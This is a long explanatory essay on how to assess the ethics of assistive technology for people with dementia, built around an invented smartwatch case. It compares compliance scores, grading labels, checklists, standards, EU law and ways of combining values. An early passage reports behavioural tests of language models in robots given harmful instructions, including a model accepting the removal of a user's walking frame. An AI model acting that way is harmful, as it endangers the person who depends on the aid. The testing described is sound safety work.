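The paper appeared in June 2024 and describes models that are now several generations old, so its results are poor evidence about a robot sold in late 2026, whether one expects newer models to do better or worse. Someone would have to run the tests again on the model inside that robot, and repeat them whenever the manufacturer replaced the model. Even if the model marks a task as acceptable, the robot may not carry it out, because it may have other safeguards or be unable to move the frame.

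### What a pass means

The same assistive system could pass all these tests, but each pass would mean something different.

| Method | What the assessor needs | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a model against SLEEC rules | Agreed rules and an accurate model | The modelled system never breaks the rules | Harms that no rule covers |
| Enforcing SLEEC rules during use | Agreed rules and reliable sensors | The system acts on the rules in the situations it detects | Situations it fails to detect |
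| Grading duties | Graded actions and cases on which ethicists agree | The system's choices match those of ethicists | Errors the ethicists share, and cases they dispute |
| Testing behaviour | Harmful instructions and the working system | The failure rate on those instructions is low | Other wordings, other situations and later versions |

None of these results shows how much time care home residents spend lost or being led by a nurse, which ECQ tries to measure. The methods are better suited to checking for conduct that should never occur, and they can support one another in doing so. The failure with the mobility aid gives rule writers a reason to forbid robots from moving such an aid out of its owner's reach without permission. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their enforcement program to work with any kind of robot control, including systems that learn. It could then block the action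 even if the language model proposed it, provided the robot could tell a walking frame from a chair.

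## What do graded scales, checklists and standards add?

Much of what matters to Mr. Alois happens before his watch does anything. Someone chooses the call threshold, decides who may see where he is, and does or doesn't deal with his complaints. A log of hints and calls records none of this. Graded scales, checklists and standards let assessors consider these arrangements, but they leave more to the assessors' judgement than a formula does.

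### From a value to a letter grade

The VCIO model gives a system a letter for each value, much as an energy label grades a refrigerator. It comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 report by researchers working under the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The model has four levels:

- Values are general concerns that should guide what people do, such as transparency or justice.
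- Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value.
- Indicators are questions that help assessors judge whether it meets a criterion.
- Observables are the possible answers to each question, ranked from best to worst.

One indicator for accountability is whether the institutions involved have agreed on who is responsible for what. A clearly defined contract ranks highest, followed by an agreement documented in some other form, an oral agreement, and no agreement.

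An indicator with ranked answers serves roughly the same purpose as a violation criterion in ECQ, but its answers can describe contracts and complaints procedures as well as minutes and events. In the following invented example for Mr. Alois's watch, the value is autonomy and the criterion is that he keeps control over the help he gets.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can he refuse help from the watch? | Yes, both hints and calls | Both, but only through staff | Hints only | No |
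| Who set the call threshold? | He did, with support | Staff, after asking him | Staff, without asking him | The manufacturer |
| How much of the time does a nurse guide him? | Under 10% | 10–24% | 25–49% | 50% or more |

Suppose he can mute the hints but can't stop the watch from calling a nurse, which earns a C. Suppose also that staff chose the threshold after asking him, which earns a B. The last grade depends on the assistive strategy. In the invented hour, a nurse guided him 20 per cent of the time when the watch called at once, which earns a B, and 6.7 per cent of the time when it waited for five failed hints, which earns an A.

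The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends combining such grades through minimum requirements instead of an average, because it regards every indicator as necessary. In the simplest version, the worst answer determines the grade, so the watch gets a C for autonomy under both strategies.

The C grade hides the difference between the strategies, which ECQ is meant to measure. But it reveals a fault that guided time misses, because a watch that summons a nurse against its wearer's wishes can still score well on that formula. The manufacturer can also see what to fix, since better navigation won't raise the grade until Mr. Alois can refuse a call. The group acknowledges that minimum requirements give a provider little incentive to improve one indicator when that wouldn't change the overall grade. It suggests adding a plus sign for systems that exceed the minimum on some indicators.

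The group stresses that nobody can deduce the indicators from the value, so people have to argue for them at every level. Its example is a lake that supplies drinking water and supports fish. Both uses require good water, but a low phosphate level is better for drinking than for the fish. A similar conflict arises if an assessor counts how often the watch sends Mr. Alois's location to staff, because frequent reports may improve his safety but harm his privacy.

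The letters describe the system regardless of where people use it. A separate risk matrix sets which letters are good enough, based on how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. Dependence is lower if a human reviews the decisions, if people can switch to another system, and if they can challenge a decision. The matrix has five classes, ranging from uses that need no rating to uses the group would prohibit. For the middle class, one condition the group suggests is at least a B on every value. Mr. Alois can't easily change watches or contest a call once the nurse is on her way, so a C for autonomy might well be too low.

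### Conditions a system must not fail

The 2020 report presented its indicators as suggestions that needed more work before being applied. A refined version from 2022 added special indicators, including a type called the negative anchor. A system that fails a negative anchor fails the whole criterion, regardless of its other grades.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, extended the model in *Implementing AI ethics* by inserting principles between values and criteria. They call the result VPCIO. In their scheme, a value is a desirable state and a principle guides action. Their three values are well-being, justice and understanding, while transparency, privacy and accountability become principles. They place respect for autonomy under justice and enhancing autonomy under well-being.

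This separation helps with the watch because a design can respect autonomy without enhancing it, or the reverse. Letting Mr. Alois refuse a call respects his autonomy, while helping him reach the clinic alone enhances it. One indicator of enhancing autonomy is whether the system encourages users to make decisions. To earn an A, the robot would have to give its operator all the relevant information, avoid pushing any option, and make it just as easy to choose something it had not suggested. A hint to turn left would probably not meet these requirements.

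Martin and colleagues also propose stricter negative anchors. In the 2022 version, a system fails one only with a G, the lowest grade, but they argue that a D can be unacceptable when safety is at stake. Their main example is a robot that searches for radiological hazards and, in one invented scenario, detects people of colour 50 per cent of the time and other people 95 per cent of the time. Because lives may depend on detection, they think this failure should make the robot fail on justice as a whole. They also discuss a face-swapping program that gives worse results when the two faces differ in skin colour, and consider it arguable that this failure should count only against the criterion.

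Whether a failure carries upwards matters a great deal. In another of their examples, the robot fails a security condition with a D but still gets a B for well-being if the failure doesn't carry upwards. An assessor of Mr. Alois's watch could make "Can the resident leave his room?" a negative anchor. A locked door would then fail the criterion outright, whereas the ECQ formulas gave it perfect scores.

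Martin and colleagues conclude that assessors have to reconsider the anchors and minimum grades for each system and use. This makes a grade fit its case better, but buyers cannot directly compare labels based on different anchors, and comparison was one of the label's original purposes.

### MISSION KI and the TÜV certificate

A German federal initiative has since built a quality standard on the model. The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes this voluntary standard, which the initiative issued in November 2025. The standard is meant for systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. The provider works out how much protection the use requires, grades the system from A to D, and compares the two to get a pass or a fail. Where the need for protection is high, only an A passes.

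The standard covers reliability, cybersecurity, data, non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight. The human oversight dimension partly covers autonomy, but no dimension covers caring and empathy, the value at the centre of the Rostock network. A watch could meet the standard without anyone considering whether residents had lost the company of the nurse who used to walk with them.

A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate to the need for protection. It doesn't quantify the remaining risk, and it lapses if the provider changes the system significantly. One source for the test criteria is a catalogue from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which presents such a catalogue, permits purely qualitative criteria when numbers don't fit an objective. It also allows a positive result before a system goes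 into operation, but recommends that once a system is in use, assessors check whether the promised processes work. Mr. Alois would benefit most from that later check.

There is little evidence from trials. *TrustifAI*, a project page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists five fields for testing the initiative's methods: skin cancer detection, risks in intubation before surgery, decisions about tumour treatment, planning for ambulance services, and training for psychotherapists. It gives no results, and the OECD entry lists no use cases. Several of these fields also seem far from the low-risk uses the finished standard is intended for, so even good results there would be weak evidence about a navigation watch.

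Companies can carry out the assessment themselves, and outside validation is optional. VDE, which helped to develop the standard, also sells support. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises a service in which VDE and the customer take turns working on the assessment and document the result jointly. This brings in expertise, but it also means that the customer pays VDE to help assess the customer's own system.

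Germany's technical inspection bodies, the TÜV organisations, plan to offer more independent checks. In November 2026, TÜV-Verband announced their first joint AI certification programme in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* and said the pilot phase had been completed successfully. The programme starts in 2027 and offers three checks, according to Hesse (2026) in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. The simplest covers basic quality and safety outside the high-risk category, another uses documents and site visits to examine how providers limit specific risks, and the most demanding also tests properties such as resistance to unexpected inputs. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care).

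Hesse also reports a TÜV survey of 1,009 people, in which 55 per cent placed most trust in independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI and 6 per cent in manufacturers. TÜV has an interest in this result, but the gap is large enough to matter for a standard that lets manufacturers grade themselves.

### MEESTAR and the uses of a checklist

MEESTAR is a German scheme made specifically for assistive technology in old age. The ethicist Arne Manzeschke and colleagues published it in 2013. Participants in a workshop discuss a system under seven dimensions: care, autonomy, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-conception, which is how people see themselves. They consider each dimension from the perspective of the individual, the organisation and society, and assign one of four levels of concern:

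1. The use is ethically harmless.
2. It raises concerns that people can deal with in practice.
3. It is so sensitive that it needs constant attention, or people should not introduce it.
4. They should reject it on ethical grounds.

Seven dimensions and three perspectives give 21 combinations to consider. For privacy, a workshop might place Mr. Alois's watch at level 2 from his own perspective, provided he can take it off. The group might choose level 3 from the organisation's perspective if someone points out that managers can see from the same log how quickly each nurse responds. Discussing self-conception would bring up the fear of stigma, which no published ECQ formula measures. In the Rostock studies, this fear made people ask for an ordinary-looking device.

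MEESTAR doesn't specify which events or durations put a system at level 2 or level 3. The participants decide by argument, and another group could reasonably rate the same watch differently. The level is therefore the result of a structured discussion, not a measurement. This matters less when the group's purpose is to find problems and change the design, but it is a weakness if a manufacturer advertises the watch as "level 2" without explaining who took part and what they objected to.

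Simpler checklists serve a similar purpose. In 2012, Godwin published one for practitioners evaluating assistive technology, based on a study with people with dementia, their families and professionals.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) piloted a draft questionnaire that, according to DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, assesses whether a use of AI is in line with the country's AI ethics principles. DTA's *Findings and recommendations* reports that close to two-thirds of survey respondents felt the questionnaire helped them identify risks that existing processes would have missed, and around 70 per cent found the questions clear. Most participants had tested only low-risk, simple uses, and the figures reflect their impressions, so they do not show whether the risks were real or whether the questionnaire overlooked worse ones.

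### Standards for designers and robot makers

IEEE 7000, which the engineering organisation IEEE published in 2021, sets out a process for considering ethical values during system design. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The development team explores how people will use the system, finds out what those affected value, and ranks these values. It then turns each important value into "ethical value requirements", and these into requirements that engineers can build and test.

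Suppose residents tell the team that they don't want to look helpless in front of visitors. The team records dignity as the value and requires that the watch not reveal to bystanders that its wearer is lost. An engineer turns this into a technical requirement that hints start with a vibration and use the loudspeaker only if the wearer doesn't respond. Because the team records each link, a tester can trace the requirement back to the residents' concern. If someone later proposes louder hints so that more wearers follow them, the team can see which value the change would affect.

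Conformity with IEEE 7000 shows that a team followed the process, but it doesn't guarantee that residents keep their dignity, and the standard sets no minimum score for dignity. An assessor can still draw violation criteria for ECQ from the requirements. For example, the assessor could count how often the loudspeaker announces a wrong turn within earshot of visitors, if someone records these incidents.

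Care robots have their own standards. BS 8611, a British guide whose second edition appeared in 2023, extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. Designers identify the hazards, judge how serious they are, reduce them and check the result, partly with users. Companies can't be certified against BS 8611 because it is guidance rather than a set of requirements.

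ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them, and ISO has been working on a revision that covers a wider range of service robots. Manufacturers have to assess and reduce hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. For the dressing robot from York, ISO 13482 covers the risk that the arm pulls a sleeve too hard, while BS 8611 covers the risk that the user feels handled like an object. Neither standard was written for smartwatches, though the list of hazards in BS 8611 would still be useful to their designers.

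### Legal conformity

Under the EU's AI Act, an assistive system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recognising emotions, or if it belongs to certain regulated products that need approval from an outside body, including many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, ensure that the system logs events, give instructions, enable human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Supporting standards are being prepared, including one on quality management, of which DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is a German draft. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025)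 notes that the Act contains only transparency requirements for limited-risk systems.

Meeting these duties is different from complying with a chosen value set. Legislators set the legal requirements for everyone, whereas a care home can choose values that suit its residents. A lawful watch could therefore handle every call in a way Mr. Alois dislikes. A watch with excellent ECQ scores could still be illegal to sell because its manufacturer had no technical documentation.

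The logs required by law could still provide part of the record needed for ECQ. They might show when the watch gave a hint and called a nurse, but probably not when the nurse took Mr. Alois by the arm.

### Who judges, and what follows from a poor grade

| Method | Who judges | Evidence | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQ | People choose the criteria and interpret the scores | Logs, observation or simulation | None, unless someone has agreed to act on it |
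| VCIO and MISSION KI | The provider, an outside auditor or both | Documents and technical tests | No pass under the standard |
| MEESTAR | Workshop participants | Their knowledge and arguments | A recommendation to change or drop the system |
| IEEE 7000 | The development team, possibly with an auditor | Records linking values to requirements | No claim of conformity |
| ISO 13482 | The manufacturer or a testing body | Risk assessment and safety tests | No claim of conformity |
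| High-risk duties under EU law | The provider, in some cases an outside body, and the authorities | Technical documentation, tests and logs | Authorities can keep the product off the market |

Two assessors who apply the same ECQ formula to the same record should get the same score. They may disagree about which formula to use, as the rival definitions of autonomy showed, but they know exactly where they disagree. VCIO fixes the questions and possible answers, and the assessor chooses the answer that fits. The choice is easy for some indicators, such as whether a home has a contract assigning responsibility. It is harder for others, such as whether an organisation deals openly with mistakes, where the director could easily give an A and a night nurse a C.

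It is not yet known how often assessors would disagree. Martin and colleagues used fictional grades, which can't show this, and the Australian figures on clear questions don't include a comparison of completed assessments. Physicians often disagreed on a related task in the study by Chandak and colleagues, so assessors might too. A care home could test agreement cheaply by having two people grade the same watch independently before they discuss it. If their grades differ, the home should review the questions before blaming either assessor.

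The voluntary schemes have little force by themselves. A manufacturer whose watch fails the MISSION KI standard can leave the result out of its brochure, as long as the watch meets its legal requirements. VDE suggests that public buyers could use the standard's criteria to compare products, which would give the grades some influence on sales. A care home could go further and write the minimum grades into its purchase contract, with a right to return the watches if they fall below those grades in a later assessment made while residents are using them.

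## Can scores on different values be combined into one verdict?

However many values a care home scores, it has to set Mr. Alois's watch to one call threshold. Schicktanz and colleagues call finding the best strategy a standard optimisation problem for engineers, provided that a value model exists. But their value model gives a separate score for each value and no rule for combining them, so it doesn't determine which of the two strategies to choose in the invented hour.

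| Violation (lower is better) | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by a nurse | 20% (12 minutes) | 6.7% (4 minutes) |
| Lost and alone | 5% (3 minutes) | 16.7% (10 minutes) |

One strategy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other here. Assessors can discard a dominated strategy without deciding how much each value matters, so it makes sense to check for dominance first.

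If we assume each episode would have unfolded the same way up to the call, we can also work out the results for call thresholds between A's and B's.

| Call threshold | Minutes guided | Minutes lost and alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strategy A) | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 (strategy B) | 4 | 10 |

A threshold of 2 dominates 3, 4 and 5, and a threshold of 0 dominates 1. Strategy B was therefore a poor choice for this hour, whatever the relative weight of autonomy and safety. Nobody could have known that in advance, because it depends on the second prompt working in two of the three episodes.

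Whether one system dominates the other also depends on the violation criteria. If autonomy is scored by prompts plus guided episodes instead of guided time, A dominates B. If autonomy is scored by guided time and safety by the average time to regain orientation, B dominates A.

### Weights, ceilings and priorities

When no strategy dominates, the assessors need a rule for choosing. Several reasonable rules disagree about A and B.

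| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B if guided time has more than about 0.47 of the weight, A if it has less |
| Ceiling of 10% on each violation | Both fail |
| Strict priority for safety | A |
| Strict priority for autonomy | B |

The weighted sum is *w* × guided time + (1 − *w*) × time lost and alone, where *w* is the weight on autonomy. The two strategies tie when *w* is 7/15, or about 0.47. Under strategy B, Mr. Alois is led for eight fewer minutes than under A but spends seven more minutes lost and alone. B is therefore better only if a minute of being led by a nurse is more than seven-eighths as bad as a minute lost and alone. Most people would probably reject that, and so prefer A.

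Even with equal weights, the verdict depends on how the scores are scaled. Equal weights on the unscaled scores treat a minute of each kind as equally bad and favour B by 11.7 to 12.5. If the assessors first divide each score by the worse of the two results for that value, equal weights favour A by 0.65 to 0.67. The rescaling changes how many guided minutes count as much as one lost minute, and someone has to justify that rate under either method.

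A weighted sum also assumes that the rate stays constant. The tenth minute of being lost counts no more than the first, even if Mr. Alois panics after five. This can push the choice to extremes. In the earlier calculation, a prompt took a minute and worked one time in five, and a nurse took one minute to arrive. If she then guides him for four minutes, each increase in the threshold adds as much time lost and alone, on average, as it removes in guided time. The best threshold under a weighted sum is then 0 if lost minutes count for more and the highest available if guided minutes count for more, so no fixed weight makes two or three prompts the single best choice.

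Setting a ceiling for each score can combine them into one verdict. With the same timings, if the home allows an average of at most 3 minutes guided and 2.5 minutes lost and alone per episode, only a threshold of 2 passes, with 2.6 and 2.4 minutes. But small changes to a ceiling can change the verdict. In Mr. Alois's hour, both strategies fail a common ceiling of 10 per cent, only B passes at 17 per cent, and both pass at 20 per cent.

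Giving safety strict priority needs no exchange rate, but it would justify any amount of guided time to prevent one second of being lost. A milder rule gives safety priority only up to a limit. If the home accepts up to 12 per cent of the hour being spent lost and alone, and then minimises guided time, it should choose a threshold of 2.

The log isn't enough to decide which rule to use, because supporters of A and B can agree on what happened in every minute of the hour and still disagree about how bad those minutes were.

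Researchers can ask people how much weight each value should have. *Elicitation of quantitative, choice-based preferences for Person-Centered Care*, a German study protocol, describes a planned survey of people aged 60 or over with mild cognitive impairment or early to mid-stage dementia. The survey uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare criteria two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. The researchers will then calculate weights from the answers and check whether the answers are consistent. They also plan to compare patients' preferences with physicians' judgements.

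For the watch, it would be better to ask whether Mr. Alois would accept eight more minutes with a nurse to avoid seven minutes lost and alone than to ask whether safety matters more than autonomy, because the answer to the broader question depends on how much of each is at stake. Discrete choice experiments present people with specific trade-offs of this kind. In *Aging in place preferences of older adults with cognitive impairment*, Dutch researchers also had participants think aloud as they chose, which can show whether someone is weighing the options or has misunderstood them.

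### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for a rate because autonomy and safety are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit. Some comparisons are still possible. A strategy that spares Mr. Alois one minute with a nurse but leaves him lost all afternoon is clearly worse than A, whatever the unit.

Comparisons are harder when the differences are more balanced. Suppose someone thinks carefully about strategies A and B and judges neither to be better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to A, such as the nurse arriving five seconds sooner, would make it the better strategy. But the person may well still judge neither to be better after that improvement, which suggests that A and B were not equal.

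The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par are still comparable, which a series of small changes can show. A is clearly better than a dreadful version of B that leaves Mr. Alois lost for nearly the whole hour. If we improve that version a few seconds at a time until it becomes B, no single step seems large enough to make comparable options incomparable, so A and B must be comparable too.

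Many philosophers distrust this argument because it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. John Broome has argued that in such cases it is vague which option is better, so no fourth relation is needed.

In practice, someone has to set the threshold anyway. A home that chooses B over A acts as if a guided minute were more than seven-eighths as bad as a lost one. Telling the managers this is useful because they may be surprised and change their minds. But the choice doesn't prove that they had such a rate in mind, or that they would apply it to another resident.

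If A and B are on a par, choosing either is reasonable, but switching between them can leave the home worse off. The home might move from A to B, and a year later from B to a version of A in which the nurse arrives slightly later. Each move could look acceptable, yet together they would replace A with a worse version of it.

In the EIDEC final report, Schicktanz and colleagues observe that utilitarian, duty-based and other ethical systems are not easily reconciled. They add that each system corresponds to a policy, which picks the best action in each situation, and that every policy maximises some reward function. Such a function always exists, because one can give 1 point to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to the others. Strategies A and B each maximise a function of this kind, so its existence doesn't help with the choice or show that autonomy and safety can be measured in the same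 unit.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a shared ranking?

The discussion so far has considered one person weighing two values, but several people may disagree about how to weigh them. Shaukat and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a system of values and its preference structure, and that such a structure may not exist, by Arrow's impossibility theorem.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of some options into a group ranking. In its usual modern form, it considers five conditions:

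- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so if the group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule can meet all five.

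Majority voting, for example, can break the second condition. Suppose the home is deciding between a watch that calls early, a watch that calls late and no watch. Mr. Alois's daughter prefers them in that order. Mr. Alois prefers late calls, then no watch, then early calls. A nurse would prefer no watch, but if there is one, she wants it to call early, before he has wandered far. A majority then prefers early calls to late calls, late calls to no watch, and no watch to early calls, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

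The remark by Shaukat and colleagues is therefore correct if it means that a given rule may fail to produce a shared ranking for a given group. But the theorem doesn't show that people in a nursing home can't agree. If they all have the same ranking, the group can adopt it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a morally correct ranking of values, since it is about combining opinions rather than justifying them.

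The theorem is also less of an obstacle to setting a call threshold than it might seem. Thresholds lie on a line from 0 to 5. If each person has a favourite and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle favourite wins. If Mr. Alois wants 5, his daughter 0 and the nurse 2, the result is 2. The theorem does not rule this out because its first condition no longer applies, since the rule only has to work for rankings of this shape.

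The theorem can also be applied to values by treating autonomy, safety and justice as voters that each rank the strategies. Giving safety strict priority then breaks the last condition, because safety decides everything except ties. But this version of the problem arises only if assessors keep just the rankings and discard the amounts. ECQ scores include the amounts, so assessors can use a weighted sum, though they still need an exchange rate between the values.

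The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people. If we can compare them, adding them up satisfies suitably adapted versions of all the conditions. Here are invented strengths for the three people in the circular vote.

| | Early calls | Late calls | No watch |
|---|---|---|---|
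| Daughter | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Mr. Alois | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Nurse | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 17 |

Late calls win because the daughter minds them much less than having no watch. However, scoring everyone from 0 to 10 assumes that each person has the same amount at stake. If the nurse's preferences were twice as strong, having no watch would win by 27 to 18. ECQ can't be used to compare how much each person has at stake. It can show that two residents were both lost for ten minutes, but not that one enjoyed the walk and the other was terrified.

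Assessors can avoid some of the disagreement by scoring a system under many preference structures, as Shaukat and colleagues propose, although they don't vary the weights in their first study. Of the six thresholds in Mr. Alois's hour, a threshold of 0 scores best if autonomy has less than a third of the weight, and a threshold of 2 scores best if it has more. Strategy B never scores best as long as safety has any weight, so people who disagree strongly about the weights can still agree to reject it.

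### Value profiles from interviews

A home could also give residents different settings instead of seeking a single ranking for everyone. Buhr, Welsch and Shaukat pursue this idea in *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification*. They used 27 interviews with people with dementia and family carers to develop several "ideal-typical" value profiles, which are simplified patterns that real people resemble to different degrees. They then applied the profiles in a computer simulation, using ECQ to put the interviewees' moral preferences on a scale.

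In the EIDEC final report, Schicktanz and colleagues describe interviews with 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers, recruited through local associations, care homes and a geriatric clinic in Oldenburg. Some carers took part by telephone, but the researchers met everyone with dementia in person because gestures and facial expressions helped them communicate. An illustrator drew scenes to explain unfamiliar devices, such as a robot that helps people dress.

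Schicktanz and colleagues describe two types of people with widely different profiles. People of the "individual self-determination" type want directions but no reports to others, and they reject restrictions on where they can go. People of the "relational autonomy" type accept any technology that keeps them from wandering or getting lost, including tracking and alarms, because they want to relieve their carers. Schicktanz and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical justification for giving everyone the same profile.

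These descriptions do not translate directly into a weight or a call threshold. For the first type, both strategies for Mr. Alois's watch are unacceptable because both inform a nurse. No weight on guided time properly expresses this prohibition. The second type would allow the watch to call at once, as in strategy A, but this takes 12 minutes of a nurse's time, compared with 4 under strategy B. Someone who mainly wants to spare the carers might therefore prefer B, although A leaves Mr. Alois lost for less time. The designers would have to ask a further question before setting the watch.

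Interviews with 27 people can show that such different attitudes exist, but are a weak basis for estimating how common each one is.

### Letting residents choose

Buhr, Welsch and Shaukat suggest that people with dementia could in future choose the profile that suits them best, which would be easier than choosing a weight. Schicktanz and colleagues point out that almost anyone would struggle to say how many hints a watch should give before calling a carer, because it is hard to imagine what the answer would mean in practice. They propose showing people the consequences in simulations before asking them.

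For example, once the home knew how often Mr. Alois follows a prompt, staff could tell him that with one setting a nurse would come every time he got lost, and with another she would come perhaps one time in three, but he would usually be on his own for longer. *An instrument to facilitate value driven conversations* presents value cards that might help start such a conversation. The cards adapt psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of ten basic values to different levels of education and language, and were tested in 34 interviews with people involved in using surveillance technology in nursing homes.

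A profile should be a starting point that residents can adjust. Mr. Alois might agree to alert a nurse but not his daughter, and he couldn't express that by choosing between two fixed packages. His choice is also limited by the legal restrictions and liability that Schicktanz and colleagues mention, and by other residents' claim on the nurses' time. If everyone chose immediate calls, nurses might arrive so late that the setting no longer made anyone safer.

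Relatives may misjudge what a resident who can't choose would want. In the study by Reamy and colleagues, carers underestimated how much five values mattered to the people they looked after. For *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016) interviewed 60 pairs, each made up of a family carer and a person with early dementia who could still make decisions. Both answered questions about treatment in the person's present state, after a severe stroke with coma, and with terminal cancer, and the researchers compared the answers. A home could check for misjudgments about the watch in the same way, by asking Mr. Alois and his daughter separately what they would choose for him while he can still answer. If their answers differed, the staff would know not to rely on her guess later.

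Even when Mr. Alois can no longer take part in such an exercise, his behavior can still show some of what he prefers. The EIDEC final report stresses nonverbal expressions of preference, such as physically resisting care or choosing a particular seat. If he relaxes when a nurse takes his arm, that is a reason to call her sooner, and if he pulls away, that is a reason to wait longer or try a different nurse.

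His earlier choice may then conflict with his present behaviour. Suppose he chose late calls while his dementia was mild, but is now frightened whenever he gets lost. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier, competent wishes should keep their authority because they express a view of how that person's whole life should go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that following those wishes can sacrifice the interests of the person as they are now. *Limits to respect for autonomy principle when caring for people with dementia* (Segawa and Alpinar-Segawa, 2025) describes how carers must consider what respect requires as the abilities needed for self-determination decline.

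Dresser's side seems stronger for a call threshold. Dworkin's argument is most persuasive for decisions that affect the shape of a whole life, such as whether to prolong it, and few people see the number of prompts on a watch that way. The setting is also easy to reverse, so staff can lower the threshold for a week and see whether he is calmer.

A change in the user's preferences also changes the weighted scores. If Mr. Alois once gave autonomy a weight of 0.6, strategy B's weighted violation score for the hour was 10.7 and A's was 14. If his present behaviour suggests a weight of 0.3, B's score rises to 13.7 and A's falls to 9.5. The watch's behaviour is the same under both weightings, so anyone comparing its scores from year to year needs to know which weights the assessors used.

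## Does a good score show that the value was respected?

Weighing autonomy against safety makes sense only if the autonomy score reflects autonomy. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' ways of testing validity into computing. They distinguish a construct, such as autonomy, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable stand-in used to calculate the score.

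In one of their examples, American hospitals offered extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and often used predicted costs to find them. But cost is a poor measure of need because it also depends on access to care. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Under one model that predicted costs, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

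The first autonomy formula for Mr. Alois's watch gives the share of time when no nurse is guiding him. In the invented hour, the share was 80 per cent under strategy A, which calls a nurse at once, and 93.3 per cent under strategy B, which waits for five failed prompts before calling one.

### Testing the autonomy score

Checking reliability before validity makes sense. A reliable score stays about the same when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

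The watch has a milder version of this problem. Suppose Mr. Alois gets lost three times every hour, a prompt works one time in five, and a nurse guides him for four minutes whenever the watch calls her. At a call threshold of 5, his percentage score would be 100 in about 30 per cent of hours, 93.3 in 44 per cent, 86.7 in 22 per cent and 80 in 4 per cent. Strategy B could therefore look like strategy A in a single hour. Averaging 30 such hours would reduce the typical error to about one percentage point.

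Averaging reduces random errors in a score, but not systematic ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, makes this distinction. If nurses always forget to log the first minute of guiding, averaging a thousand hours of records won't correct the score.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe several kinds of evidence for it. The weakest is that the scores look plausible. Guided time passes this test, since a man whom nurses guide all day seems to have little freedom.

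Content validity requires a formula to include everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. If people understand the construct in different ways, the formula's users should say which understanding they mean. Guided time leaves out whether Mr. Alois chose his destination, whether he could refuse help and who could see where he was. It also includes minutes that may not belong, such as a walk on the arm of a nurse whose help he had asked for.

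A valid score should also agree with other measures of the same thing, but only if those measures are sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools for predicting reoffending may agree because both treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, guided time from the watch's log should match guided time from a nurse's notes, but the match would show only that both had timed the same events. The rival ECQ criterion, prompts plus guided episodes, ranks A and B in the opposite order. Nobody has validated either criterion, so we can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong.

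The score should not mainly measure something other than respect for the value. Suppose that under strategy A, a frail resident gets lost as often as Mr. Alois but needs eight minutes for each guided walk. Her autonomy score is 60 per cent and his is 80, although the nurses treat them identically. If no nurse is available at any point in the hour, both score 100. Guided time therefore depends partly on walking speed and staffing, much as the hospitals' costs depended partly on access to care.

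Scores should also predict things that ought to go with autonomy but aren't in the formula, such as how often residents set out on trips of their own choosing. They should also support well-founded hypotheses about autonomy, such as that letting residents choose their own call threshold increases it. If Mr. Alois had been on strategy B and had chosen immediate calls, granting his choice would have lowered his score from 93.3 to 80 per cent. This seems to me the most damaging result for the formula.

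Jacobs and Wallach hold that a score's validity also depends on the consequences of using it, though some measurement theorists prefer to treat the two separately. For example, a care home that praised nurses for high autonomy scores might discourage them from offering a resident an arm to lean on.

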